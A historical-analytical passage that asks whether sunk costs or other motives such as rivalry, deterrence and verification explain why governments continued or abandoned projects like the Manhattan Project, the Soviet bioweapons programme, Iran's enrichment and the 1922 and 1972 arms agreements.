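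Later events fit the follow-on imperative better. In 1992 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas the contract to develop the Super Hornet, an enlarged version of a fighter the company already built. General Dynamics got no comparable replacement contract and soon sold its fighter business to Lockheed.

The Super Collider was to be a particle accelerator in a 54-mile ring under the Texas countryside. The prospect of hosting it attracted a wider constituency than the spending did. When the government invited bids for the site, 25 states entered. Each had a reason to support the project while it might win, and most lost that reason when the government chose Texas in November 1988.

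Meanwhile, the estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion. In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 to end the project. The Senate voted 57 to 42 to keep it, but the House voted against it again in October, 282 to 143, and the Senate gave way. By then the government had spent about $2 billion, workers had dug nearly 15 miles of tunnel, and the laboratory employed around 2,000 people.

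The day before the House vote in June, the same members had kept the space station by 216 to 215. NASA had spent several times as much on the station as the government had on the collider, and the station's contractors worked in many more states. The station survived and the collider didn't, as the constituency theory predicts, and a change in the political mood can't explain the difference because the votes came a day apart. But the station was also the shuttle's main future destination, and many members may have valued human spaceflight more than particle physics.

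All three cancelled programmes had yet to spend most of their expected cost. The collider had used less than a fifth of its budget, and neither aircraft had entered full production, so cancelling them saved a great deal of money. The Tennessee-Tombigbee canal, by contrast, was more than half built when it survived by two votes. The share of the cost that remains may be a better guide to a programme's chances than the amount already spent.

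## Weapons programmes that outlasted their first purpose

The American atomic bomb was close to completion when Germany's defeat removed the danger that had prompted it. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew most after the government had promised to give up such weapons. Iran kept enriching uranium after the fall of Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq, the neighbour it had most reason to fear. Past investment could plausibly explain why all three programmes continued, but so could threats from other enemies.

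### The Manhattan Project after Germany

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs. According to a U.S. Army history, its one purpose was to produce a bomb before the Germans could.

Fear of wasting money at first held back American work on uranium. In June 1940 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was in a group of scientists advising the government on it when the chairman told them he was dissolving the group. He said that if the government spent the half a million dollars or so under discussion and a chain reaction proved impossible, Congress might investigate and find that some of the advisers were not American citizens. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences*, this stopped the work for six months. Officials had spent almost nothing so far, so they could still avoid blame for a failure by not starting.

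President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. The report he was considering itemised $0.5 billion of what became an investment of more than $2 billion, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a total of $1.89 billion to the end of 1945. The uranium plants and other works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 63 per cent of this, the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took 21 per cent, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the total paid for building and equipping the sites rather than running them, so most of it was sunk before any site had produced enough material for a weapon.

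Towards the end of 1944 it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon, so he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once the Germans had clearly failed.

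*Rotblat Account* describes why other scientists with motives similar to Rotblat's stayed. Most often they were curious to see whether their calculations were correct, and wanted to put off any debate until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In his view, however, most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Nobody in his account mentions the money, but the curiosity and career fears still depended on the investment, which had made the test and the jobs possible. Rotblat had to rely on conversations from before his decision to leave or long after it, because the security chief had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for going.

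### The bill for Congress

Officials in Washington thought about the money. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, had to obtain funds from Congress without telling its members what they were for. Patterson (1945) reports in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, dated 25 February, that this had become hard. The project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. Members of Congress had heard rumours of great waste and expensive housing, and were growing restless. The War Department had already refused to let the Truman Committee, a Senate inquiry into war spending, visit Hanford. Congressman Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military appropriations, was threatening to demand an investigation unless he learned more.

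Patterson proposed to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and to let four trusted members of Congress visit the two main sites. His memorandum covers how to keep the project secret and funded, and does not discuss whether to stop it. The House subcommittee that heard his latest request for funds had raised no opposition.

James Byrnes, who directed the government's Office of War Mobilization, went further a week later. In a memorandum to Roosevelt on 3 March, he wrote that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance yet of a weapon. That figure probably included money committed but not yet paid. He warned that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed, and that even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit that it had failed. He therefore recommended a review by scientists with no connection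 to the project, and thought the work might continue on a reduced scale.

Byrnes was concerned about K, the political loss to those in charge, and in March this led him to ask for more scrutiny rather than more spending. By late May the same concern had become a reason to show results. Szilard and two colleagues visited him at home in South Carolina to argue against revealing the bomb, by a test or by an attack on Japan, before the government had decided how to handle the consequences. Byrnes had left office but was about to become Secretary of State. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes replied that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion, and asked how anyone could get money for atomic research without showing results for the money already spent.

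Byrnes's argument was about future budgets as well as past ones. Even someone who ignored sunk costs could accept it if Congress took them into account, and Szilard admitted that he saw the point. The account of the conversation comes from recollections that Szilard taped years later, and he thought Byrnes was badly wrong, but the March memorandum shows that Byrnes was worried about the same thing at the time.

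*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written two weeks after that visit, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it against Japan. It addressed the same argument, that Congress and the public would require a return on so much taxpayers' money. It replied that Americans had accepted large stocks of poison gas that their forces did not use, so they could understand keeping a weapon for extreme emergencies. It added that if nations agreed to ban atomic weapons, the plants could turn to producing power and radioactive materials.

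The historian John Dower, quoted on the international affairs website Foreign Policy In Focus, links this passage to the meeting with Byrnes. That link weakens the passage as evidence. Szilard was one of the report's seven signatories and may have brought Byrnes's argument back to Chicago, in which case the two documents are not independent evidence of how officials were thinking.

### Japan and the Soviet Union

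The war with Japan gave the government a reason to finish the bomb that was unrelated to the money already spent. On 23 April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, described its purpose without mentioning a German bomb. He expected the weapon to win the war more quickly and save American lives and treasure (Groves 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Two days later Stimson discussed the bomb with Harry Truman, who had become president that month. Stimson expected to have it within four months (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

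Groves also wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani, a critic of nuclear weapons, finds this puzzling because so many of the scientists believed they were working against Germany, and he points to an early discussion in which officials preferred Japan as the target. The US government may have built the bomb because it feared a German one and still planned to use it on Japan. If Japan was the intended target from early on, Germany's failure to build a bomb removed the scientists' reason for working on one but not the army's.

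Rivalry with the Soviet Union was another reason. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat could not vouch for the exact words, but Groves told a government hearing in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he regarded Russia as the enemy. Byrnes told Szilard that American military might would make Russia "more manageable" in eastern Europe. This pressure to compete would have existed even if the United States had spent nothing on the bomb.

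Past investment mattered because it had saved time as well as paid for factories. Patterson's $1.2 billion was about 63 per cent of what the project cost to the end of 1945, so roughly $690 million remained. The first test, in July 1945, came about two and a half years after Roosevelt's approval. A government starting from nothing in February 1945 and working at the same speed would have had a bomb in the second half of 1947, but Byrnes expected the war to end within about six months of his talk with Szilard. It therefore made sense to finish the project for use against Japan, though nobody would have started it for that purpose in 1945. This is enough to explain the rush to finish, even if officials had no wish to avoid waste.

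It is hard to tell how much the fear of Congress added, because nobody in authority seriously proposed stopping. Stimson said later that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard the president or any other responsible member of the government suggest not using atomic energy in the war. On his account, there was no decision for past spending to influence.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet army had studied disease as a weapon since the late 1920s, and after 1945 it could cite a real American programme as a reason to continue. That reason became much weaker in 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons. On 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

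Little of that programme existed before the treaty negotiations. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memorandum on its history, which the journalist David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Zaikov wrote that three Defence Ministry organisations, in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, had begun the work in the 1950s, and that 12 organisations under civilian ministries had joined them in 1971. So 12 of the 15 organisations he listed had been in the programme for about a year or less when the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Most of the investment came after the promise to stop, so a wish to avoid wasting money already spent can't explain it.

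Scientists' ambition is a better explanation. Soviet biology had lost a generation under Stalin, when Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, had his opponents dismissed or arrested. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, wanted to rebuild the field. In the early 1970s he persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, which meant military money could pay for modern laboratories. In 1973–74 the government set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drugs organisation, to do much of the work.

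Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, emigrated to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that by the late 1980s Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, and the whole Soviet programme about 60,000. He had a reason to exaggerate, since he was selling a book and his expertise, but other defectors and later visits to the sites support the general picture. The programme's cost is much harder to establish because the spending was hidden in the budgets of several ministries.

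The managers of the Soviet biological weapons programme kept building after a disaster that might have made them reconsider. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from the army's plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. In the 1980s it moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Ken Alibek directed a new factory designed to produce about 300 tonnes in a wartime production run.

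In the Soviet Union, this constituency worked through secrecy, because the few people who knew enough to advise on the programme also ran it. There was nothing like the American iron triangle, since the country had no contested elections and no legislators trading votes for factories. Alibek said that in 1990 he drafted a decree for Gorbachev to end Biopreparat's work on offensive weapons. When the signed text came back, a new paragraph required Biopreparat to keep all its facilities ready for further manufacture and development. Alibek blamed General Yuri Kalinin, the head of the organisation. If he was right, a manager had changed the decree so that it only paused the work.

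Many of the people involved, however, believed they were responding to an American programme. Alibek says he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found laboratories that had plainly given up weapons work long before. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of the cold war, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. He thought this might have helped persuade the Soviet leadership to expand its own.

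A belief in American cheating explains the decision to expand in the 1970s better than past investment does, since there was less investment to protect then. But it probably doesn't fully explain the late 1980s. A government that wanted to know whether its rival was cheating would have had much to gain from mutual inspections, yet Hoffman describes Soviet officials in 1989 preparing for foreign inspectors by hiding the evidence at their own sites. The officials also had a reason not to stop openly, since that would have meant admitting that the country had broken the convention from the beginning. Boris Yeltsin, who had taken no part in the programme, banned the work in April 1992. By then the Soviet state had collapsed and the money was running out, so his decision doesn't show that a new leader alone would have been enough to end the programme. The army's biological institutes stayed closed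 to foreign inspectors.

### Iran's enrichment programme to late 2025

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and uranium enriched to about 90 per cent is suitable for bombs. The same centrifuges can produce both, so Iran's purpose in enriching uranium is harder to identify than the purpose of an anthrax factory.

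Iran bought its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. Iran was then at war with Iraq, which was attacking Iranian troops with chemical weapons and had tried to build a nuclear bomb. Iranian officials have always said they wanted enrichment for fuel, but deterring Iraq is the most likely military purpose. American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in the autumn of 2003, but the enrichment programme continued.

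Estimates of the cost of Iran's nuclear programme depend on what they include. Vaez and Sadjadpour (2013), in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey*, estimated that the programme had cost Iran well over $100 billion, mostly in oil revenue and foreign investment lost to sanctions. The Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel, had alone cost almost $11 billion. Later figures varied with the speaker's purpose. In September 2020 President Rouhani put the damage from renewed American sanctions at $150 billion. Five months later his foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, put it at $1 trillion when seeking compensation.

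Unlike the money spent on a half-built canal, these sums do not measure a sunk investment. The revenue already lost is gone, but sanctions will take more next year if Iran continues, and that future loss is a reason to stop. Suppose sanctions cost $20 billion a year and have lasted ten years. The $200 billion already lost should not affect the decision, but the $200 billion that another ten years would cost should weigh heavily in favour of a deal. If Iranian leaders treat the past loss as a reason to hold out, they are making the mistake that Arkes and Blumer described.

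Vaez and Sadjadpour argued that Iran's nuclear programme was too entangled with national pride and sunk costs for the country simply to abandon it, so neither sanctions nor bombing was likely to end it. They expected that a lasting settlement would have to leave Iran with some nuclear activity.

The history of the negotiations partly supports this argument. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003, when it had fewer than 200 centrifuges in a small pilot plant. By 2015 it had installed about 19,000. That year's nuclear agreement limited Iran to running 5,060 of them for ten years and to enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years. Iran put about two-thirds of its machines into storage and gave up most of its enriched uranium. So a large investment did not prevent restraint, but the minimum Iran would accept had risen from no working centrifuges to several thousand.

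Iran's circumstances had changed too. When it suspended enrichment in 2003, American armies were on two of its borders, and by 2015 they had mostly left. The suspension had brought few rewards, and in 2005 Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won the presidency as a critic of such concessions. When President Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, Iran learned that it could give up centrifuges and still face sanctions. It began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021. Even a country that had never built centrifuges would have drawn some of these lessons.

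Deterrence explains much of this without reference to past investment. A state that can enrich quickly may deter an attack because its enemies fear that it would respond by building a bomb. Iran also had an old reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in return for a share of its output, but Iran never received the enriched uranium. In June 2025 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, rejected an American proposal to end enrichment on Iranian soil, saying that even a hundred power stations would be useless to a country that had to ask others for fuel. His argument was about future dependence, although a country with one reactor and a Russian fuel supplier has little need to enrich its own uranium as a safeguard.

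Bargaining is the other rival explanation. Negotiators usually get better terms if they can persuade the other side that giving way is politically impossible, so Iranian officials have a reason to talk about pride and sacrifice even if neither affects their decisions. They accepted a cap on enrichment in 2015, which suggests that some earlier refusals were opening positions. But they never offered to give up enrichment permanently, even in the 2025 talks with the Trump administration, which took place under an open threat of attack.

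Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and cruise missiles from an American submarine hit the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the war began, and its inspectors could not confirm afterwards where it was. The United Nations restored its sanctions in September. In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the damage to the plants had stopped all enrichment, but that Iran would not give up its right to enrich uranium.

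The bombing is a crude test of the investment argument. If Iran had refused zero enrichment mainly to keep using its plants, it had much less to lose by accepting once they were in ruins. But Araghchi told Fox News in July that Iran could not give up enrichment, because it was an achievement of its own scientists and "now, more than that, it is a question of national pride." The value of the plants was therefore probably not the main obstacle. A wish not to have suffered for nothing could explain his answer, but the attack had also strengthened the case for a deterrent, and he was speaking to an American audience during a dispute over terms.

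### Where past spending appears in the documents

The clearest written evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. In a memorandum of March 1945, Byrnes, a senior official, worried about the political consequences if $2 billion produced no result, and he sought an outside review. The claim that he later used the same concern to argue for revealing the bomb rests on Szilard's memory. No document shows that Roosevelt or Truman would have stopped the project, or kept the bomb unused, if the project had cost less.

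The papers that Hoffman describes show when the Soviet programme grew and how officials concealed it, and Alibek's story of the altered decree suggests that managers protected their organisation. Neither shows that anyone continued because of money already spent. Outside analysts infer the role of sunk costs in Iran from public speeches and bargaining positions. Records of Iranian leaders' private discussions might confirm this inference, especially if they showed an official who accepted that enrichment had no further use but still refused to give it up.

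## Weapons given up before and after heavy investment

The American, Soviet and Iranian programmes all outlasted their first purpose, but governments have also scrapped weapons that had cost them a great deal. If past investment makes restraint harder to accept, it should be easier for governments to give up weapons before building them than afterwards. The table lists four decisions to give up weapons after heavy investment, one made before it, and one refusal. In the refusal, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences but not MIRVs, missiles that each carry several warheads aimed at different targets.

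| Weapon | Stage reached | Sum spent | Given up | Kept | Verification | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | In service and under construction | Over $330 million on 15 unfinished American ships | Most unfinished ships and many old ones | Newer ships, cruisers, submarines, aircraft | No inspections | To end a costly competition |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | In stock | Hundreds of millions of dollars | All weapons and stocks | Defensive research, chemical weapons | None | Effects nobody could control |
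| South African nuclear weapons, 1989–91 | Six complete, a seventh unfinished | 700–800 million rand, by the official account | All the weapons | Weapons-grade uranium, know-how | Inspections afterwards | The threat had receded |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes, one on sale | No reliable total | Use and transfer | All other military lasers | None | Needless suffering |
| Missile defences, 1972 | One Soviet system working, two American sites under construction | Billions of dollars | Nationwide defence | Two sites each | Satellites | To slow the arms race |
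| MIRVs, 1972 | In service in the United States, untested in the Soviet Union | No separate total | Nothing | Everything | None agreed | None |

### Half-built battleships

On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 15 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) that American yards were still building. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on them, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the printed record of the opening speeches. Some were 60 to more than 80 per cent complete. Hughes also offered to scrap 15 older battleships, for a total of 30 ships and 845,740 tons by The Spectator's (1921) count.

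In return he asked Britain to abandon four new ships that it had spent money on but not yet started building, and to dispose of 19 old ones. He asked Japan to give up seven new ships, eight more that existed only as plans, and ten old ones. Nobody would start another capital ship for ten years.

Hughes admitted that the governments could not abandon their building programmes "without heavy loss". But he said the main difficulty was competition, because each country's programme led its rivals to start another. A battleship's usefulness depends mainly on how it compares with the other side's battleships. A fleet of 500,000 tons facing one of 300,000 has the same advantage as a fleet of a million tons facing one of 600,000. If all three countries cut in proportion, each would save the remaining cost of its ships and lose little of their benefit.

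The conference was a good test of whether rivalry or past spending had kept the yards building, because an agreement could remove the pressure to race without recovering the $330 million already spent. The governments signed a treaty on 6 February 1922 and scrapped most of the ships, so rivalry had probably mattered more.

Money was also a reason to stop. All three countries faced economic and political difficulties at home, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, and scrapping the ships would save the United States hundreds of millions of dollars. Twelve of the 15 American ships were less than 40 per cent complete, so most of the money for them had not yet been spent.

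The bargaining over the nearly finished ships fits the idea of a trap better. Hughes had listed Japan's *Mutsu* for scrapping, but the Japanese replied that she was already in commission and that schoolchildren had helped to pay for her. Japan kept the ship, and to restore the balance, the United States completed two of its own and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. Japan had a sound reason to keep the *Mutsu* because no construction costs remained, but citing the schoolchildren's money was an appeal to sunk cost. But the US Navy stopped work on the *Washington* when she was about three-quarters finished and later sank her as a target.

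The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes a 1932 memorandum in which the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Yards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes left naval aircraft out of his proposal because owners could easily adapt certain commercial aircraft for naval use. The treaty held back battleship building until the mid-1930s, but the same navies competed in cruisers.

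### Germ weapons and a secret arsenal

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He was giving up a finished capability that appeared to work. The programme had begun during the Second World War. It had a factory in Arkansas and munitions already filled with agents, and the military had tested agents over large areas of the Pacific.

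Biological weapons had little value to a country with nuclear weapons. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Biological weapons act slowly and unpredictably, so they are hard to use in battle. They are also cheap, so a great power that showed how useful they were would mainly be helping poorer enemies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep an offensive option, but the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, favoured ending the programme.

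Nixon kept the weapons that the military expected to need. He promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile, along with the tear gas and herbicides American troops were using in Vietnam. The chemical arsenal was larger and had cost more than the biological one, so investment could explain why he kept it. Its military value is at least as good an explanation, because chemical weapons act quickly and the Soviet Union had plenty of them.

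Nobody checked that the Americans had kept their promise. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the CIA had held on to about 11 grams of shellfish poison despite the president's order. Soviet leaders, who expanded their own programme after 1972, could not confirm by inspection that the American one had ended.

South Africa gave up even more of what it had built. By 1989 it had six nuclear bombs and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president that September and soon ordered an end to the programme. South Africa dismantled the bombs, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and revealed the bombs' existence in March 1993. De Klerk put the programme's cost at 700 to 800 million rand. Keeping six finished bombs would have cost little, so under the decision rule an owner who still valued them should have kept them.

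South Africa's bombs had lost their value to the government that controlled them. De Klerk said that the threat had gone. Cuban troops were leaving Angola under an agreement of December 1988, and the Cold War was ending. The bombs also hindered better relations with the West. Many observers suspected that the white government also did not want to hand nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

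South Africa's nuclear programme also had few defenders. Like the A-12 aircraft, it had been secret, so its supporters could not campaign in public, and Armscor, the state company that made the bombs, had other weapons to build. Secrecy had protected the Soviet biological programme, but it made closure easier in South Africa, where the president wanted to end the programme and had the power to do so. But the government kept the weapons-grade uranium, and its engineers still knew how to make a bomb. International inspectors examined the sites and production records only after the weapons were gone.

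### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is a standard example of stopping a weapon early. In October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol that forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned for a ban since the 1980s. The United States resisted until the Pentagon changed its policy that September, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser around the time of the conference.

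The ban came later than its reputation suggests, when several armies had prototypes and a Chinese company was already offering a laser that could damage eyes. But no army had come to rely on such weapons, and no large industry made them. The investment was small compared with that in a fleet or a nuclear arsenal.

The protocol also required little of governments. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the ban exempts these even if they accidentally blind somebody. It also allows lasers that attack cameras and gunsights. Governments may still develop and make the banned weapons, but may not use or transfer them. An army that can shoot an enemy soldier gains little by blinding him instead, and its own soldiers would be exposed to the same weapon. The weapon's low military value could therefore explain the ban as well as low investment does.

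### Missile defence and MIRVs in one negotiation

Comparing battleships in 1922 with lasers in 1995 can't isolate the effect of investment, because almost everything else differed too. The agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972 offer a closer comparison, because the same two governments negotiated over missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles at the same time. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two small missile-defence sites. An interim agreement capped the number of missile launchers for five years but not the number of warheads on each missile. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American records to trace the decisions behind this difference.

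MIRVs and missile defences developed alongside each other. The Johnson administration approved work on MIRVs in 1965, partly so that American missiles could overwhelm defences like those the Soviet Union was building around Moscow in 1966. The first MIRV test took place on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 the Air Force had flown seven tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more in the next year. Nixon also wanted a missile-defence system called Safeguard, with 12 sites and 19 radars. It survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969.

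In mid-1969, the United States had no MIRVs in service and no working missile defences. Gerard Smith, the head of the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed to "Stop Where We Are" by banning both and freezing the number of launchers. His agency warned that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles by 1978. A force of 400 such missiles could then send 3,200 warheads at America's missile silos.

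Nixon forbade Smith to propose this to the Soviets. In October he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Kieninger argues that the two men hoped to regain the nuclear superiority that the United States was losing as the Soviet arsenal grew. The money already spent on MIRVs cannot explain much of that decision, since the expensive stage had not begun. Fear of Congress cannot explain much of it either, because in 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate halt to deploying new weapons.

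Problems with verification don't explain the refusal either, at least in 1969, when officials expected satellites or radar to detect a test in flight. Once a country had tested enough to trust the design, however, it could put extra warheads on missiles that looked the same from above. Only inspectors on the ground could count those warheads, so a ban had to come before either side had finished testing.

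Nixon and Kissinger used this difficulty to prevent an agreement. In April 1970, to satisfy Congress, the United States proposed a MIRV ban, but with inspections that the White House expected Moscow to reject. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment but allowed production. The Soviet reply would have banned production and deployment but permitted testing, and it allowed no inspections. Each proposal suited the country that wrote it, since the Americans had already tested MIRVs and the Soviets had not.

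Investment in the tests made restraint harder because the tests taught engineers how to build a design the United States could rely on, and made a later promise not to use that design much harder to check. This effect didn't depend on anyone being reluctant to waste money. The same can happen with any capability that is easy to observe during development but easy to hide afterwards.

The American MIRVs entered service in 1970. Two years later the ABM Treaty ruled out the large Soviet missile defences they were supposed to overwhelm, but the programme continued. A July 1970 memorandum by David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, suggests that countering such defences had already become a secondary reason for the programme. He wrote that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviets kept a small missile defence around Moscow.

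Missile defence was easier to give up because each side expected to gain less from it. Attackers could add warheads more cheaply than defenders could add interceptors, and both governments feared an expensive race. The sites also needed large radars, which satellites could photograph. In a 1972 speech quoted by The Space Review, Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, said photographic satellites were the primary means of verifying the agreements.

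Past investment shaped the exceptions in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which let each country defend its capital and one field of missiles. The Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow, and the United States could finish the Safeguard site it was building in North Dakota. The United States abandoned a second, partly built site in Montana. The North Dakota site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. By then Safeguard had cost about $6 billion. Congress stopped funding the completed system once it thought the system was of little use, even though almost no construction costs remained.

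Military value therefore best explains the original difference between the two weapons. The American lead in MIRVs was brief, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. A ban in 1969 might have suited the United States better, but Kieninger accepts that nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed to Smith's plan, which would have left the United States as the only side that had tested the technology.

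### Monitoring and the fear of exposure

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because the monitoring it requires can make a state easier to attack. A state will accept limits only if it can tell whether its rival is cheating. But inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where the permitted ones are and how to attack them. If the least monitoring that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement.

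Their condition for deterring secret cheating can be written simply. Let S be what the two countries together gain from an agreement, and G what a cheat would gain by arming successfully, compared with being caught. Let k be the cost of an attempt, λ the chance that it succeeds within a given period, and τ the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the agreement can hold if

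[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the largest reward for honesty that a cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

The formula has no term for money already spent, but past investment can still matter by making a new attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the agreement holds as long as the other side would notice at least a third of unfinished attempts. If experienced engineers remain from earlier work on the weapon and double the chance of success to 20 per cent, the other side must notice at least seven-eighths of unfinished attempts. A country that has built a weapon before can rebuild it faster, so it has to accept closer inspection before others will believe it has stopped.

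Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's main example of how disarmament can go wrong. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but still had the people to restart them, so only very intrusive inspections could reassure the United States, which was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspecting the programmes meant exposing how he was protected. Iraq therefore obstructed the inspectors even though it had no weapons left to hide.

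The theory also implies that a cap is easier to agree on than a complete ban once a state has the skill to build the weapon. One extra nuclear weapon matters much less if a country is allowed a hundred than if it is allowed none. The treaties of 1922 and 1972 both left each side with most of the weapons it already had in service. In April 1970 the diplomat Llewellyn Thompson warned Nixon that the Soviets could never agree to give up so many missiles they had just built, and the agreement two years later capped launchers without requiring such cuts.

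Heavy investment doesn't always make monitoring harder, since a shipyard or a radar is easier to watch than a laboratory. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, including hundreds already in service, despite the money already spent on them. They overcame the inspection problem by limiting inspectors' access to missile factories and using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of others.

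Coe and Vaynman support their theory by comparing the 1972 agreements with a freeze on nuclear missiles that the United States proposed in 1964. They argue that the freeze failed because it needed inspections, which satellites had made unnecessary by 1972. But the balance of forces had also changed. Kieninger explains that the Soviets rejected the freeze while they were behind and wanted to negotiate only after they had caught up. On this account, Soviet spending in the 1960s made restraint easier to accept, because a freeze no longer meant permanent inferiority.

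The theory also barely covers states that no longer want a weapon. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would arm without an agreement, and set aside the case in which it would not as uninteresting. Nixon's renunciation and South Africa's disarmament largely belong to that second case, since neither government was waiting for a rival to accept limits.

### Preventive war

The political scientist William Spaniel attributes failed agreements to changes in whether a rival could credibly attack to stop a weapon from being built. If the rival could never credibly attack, the two sides can usually agree, because the rival would rather make concessions than face the weapon. Agreements fail when an attack is not credible now but soon will be. The rival could stop making concessions once it was able to attack, so the other state cannot rely on its promises and builds the weapon while it still can.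 Spaniel applies this to the Soviet Union after 1945, when the United States was too exhausted for another war but might recover.

On this logic, past investment leads a state to demand more for restraint but does not rule out an agreement. Suppose a bomb costs 10 to build and would win its owner concessions worth 15. Before starting, the state should accept any offer above 5 not to build it. After spending 9, it should hold out for more than 14, because finishing costs only 1. The rival would still prefer any deal worth less than 15 to conceding 15, so a bargain remains possible, but within a much narrower range. If an attack will soon become credible, the state may refuse a deal at either stage, and it has more reason to hurry when the bomb is nearly complete.

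Spaniel's theory fits some of Iran's behaviour, such as suspending enrichment while American armies were close by and expanding it after most of them had left. It applies much less well to battleships, lasers or South Africa's bombs, since nobody was preparing a preventive war to stop them.

### Giving up what has lost its value

Looking only at famous treaties could make restraint seem rarer than it is. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many lesser-known possible cases and describes some in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). They include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks people overlook such cases because unbuilt weapons leave little trace.

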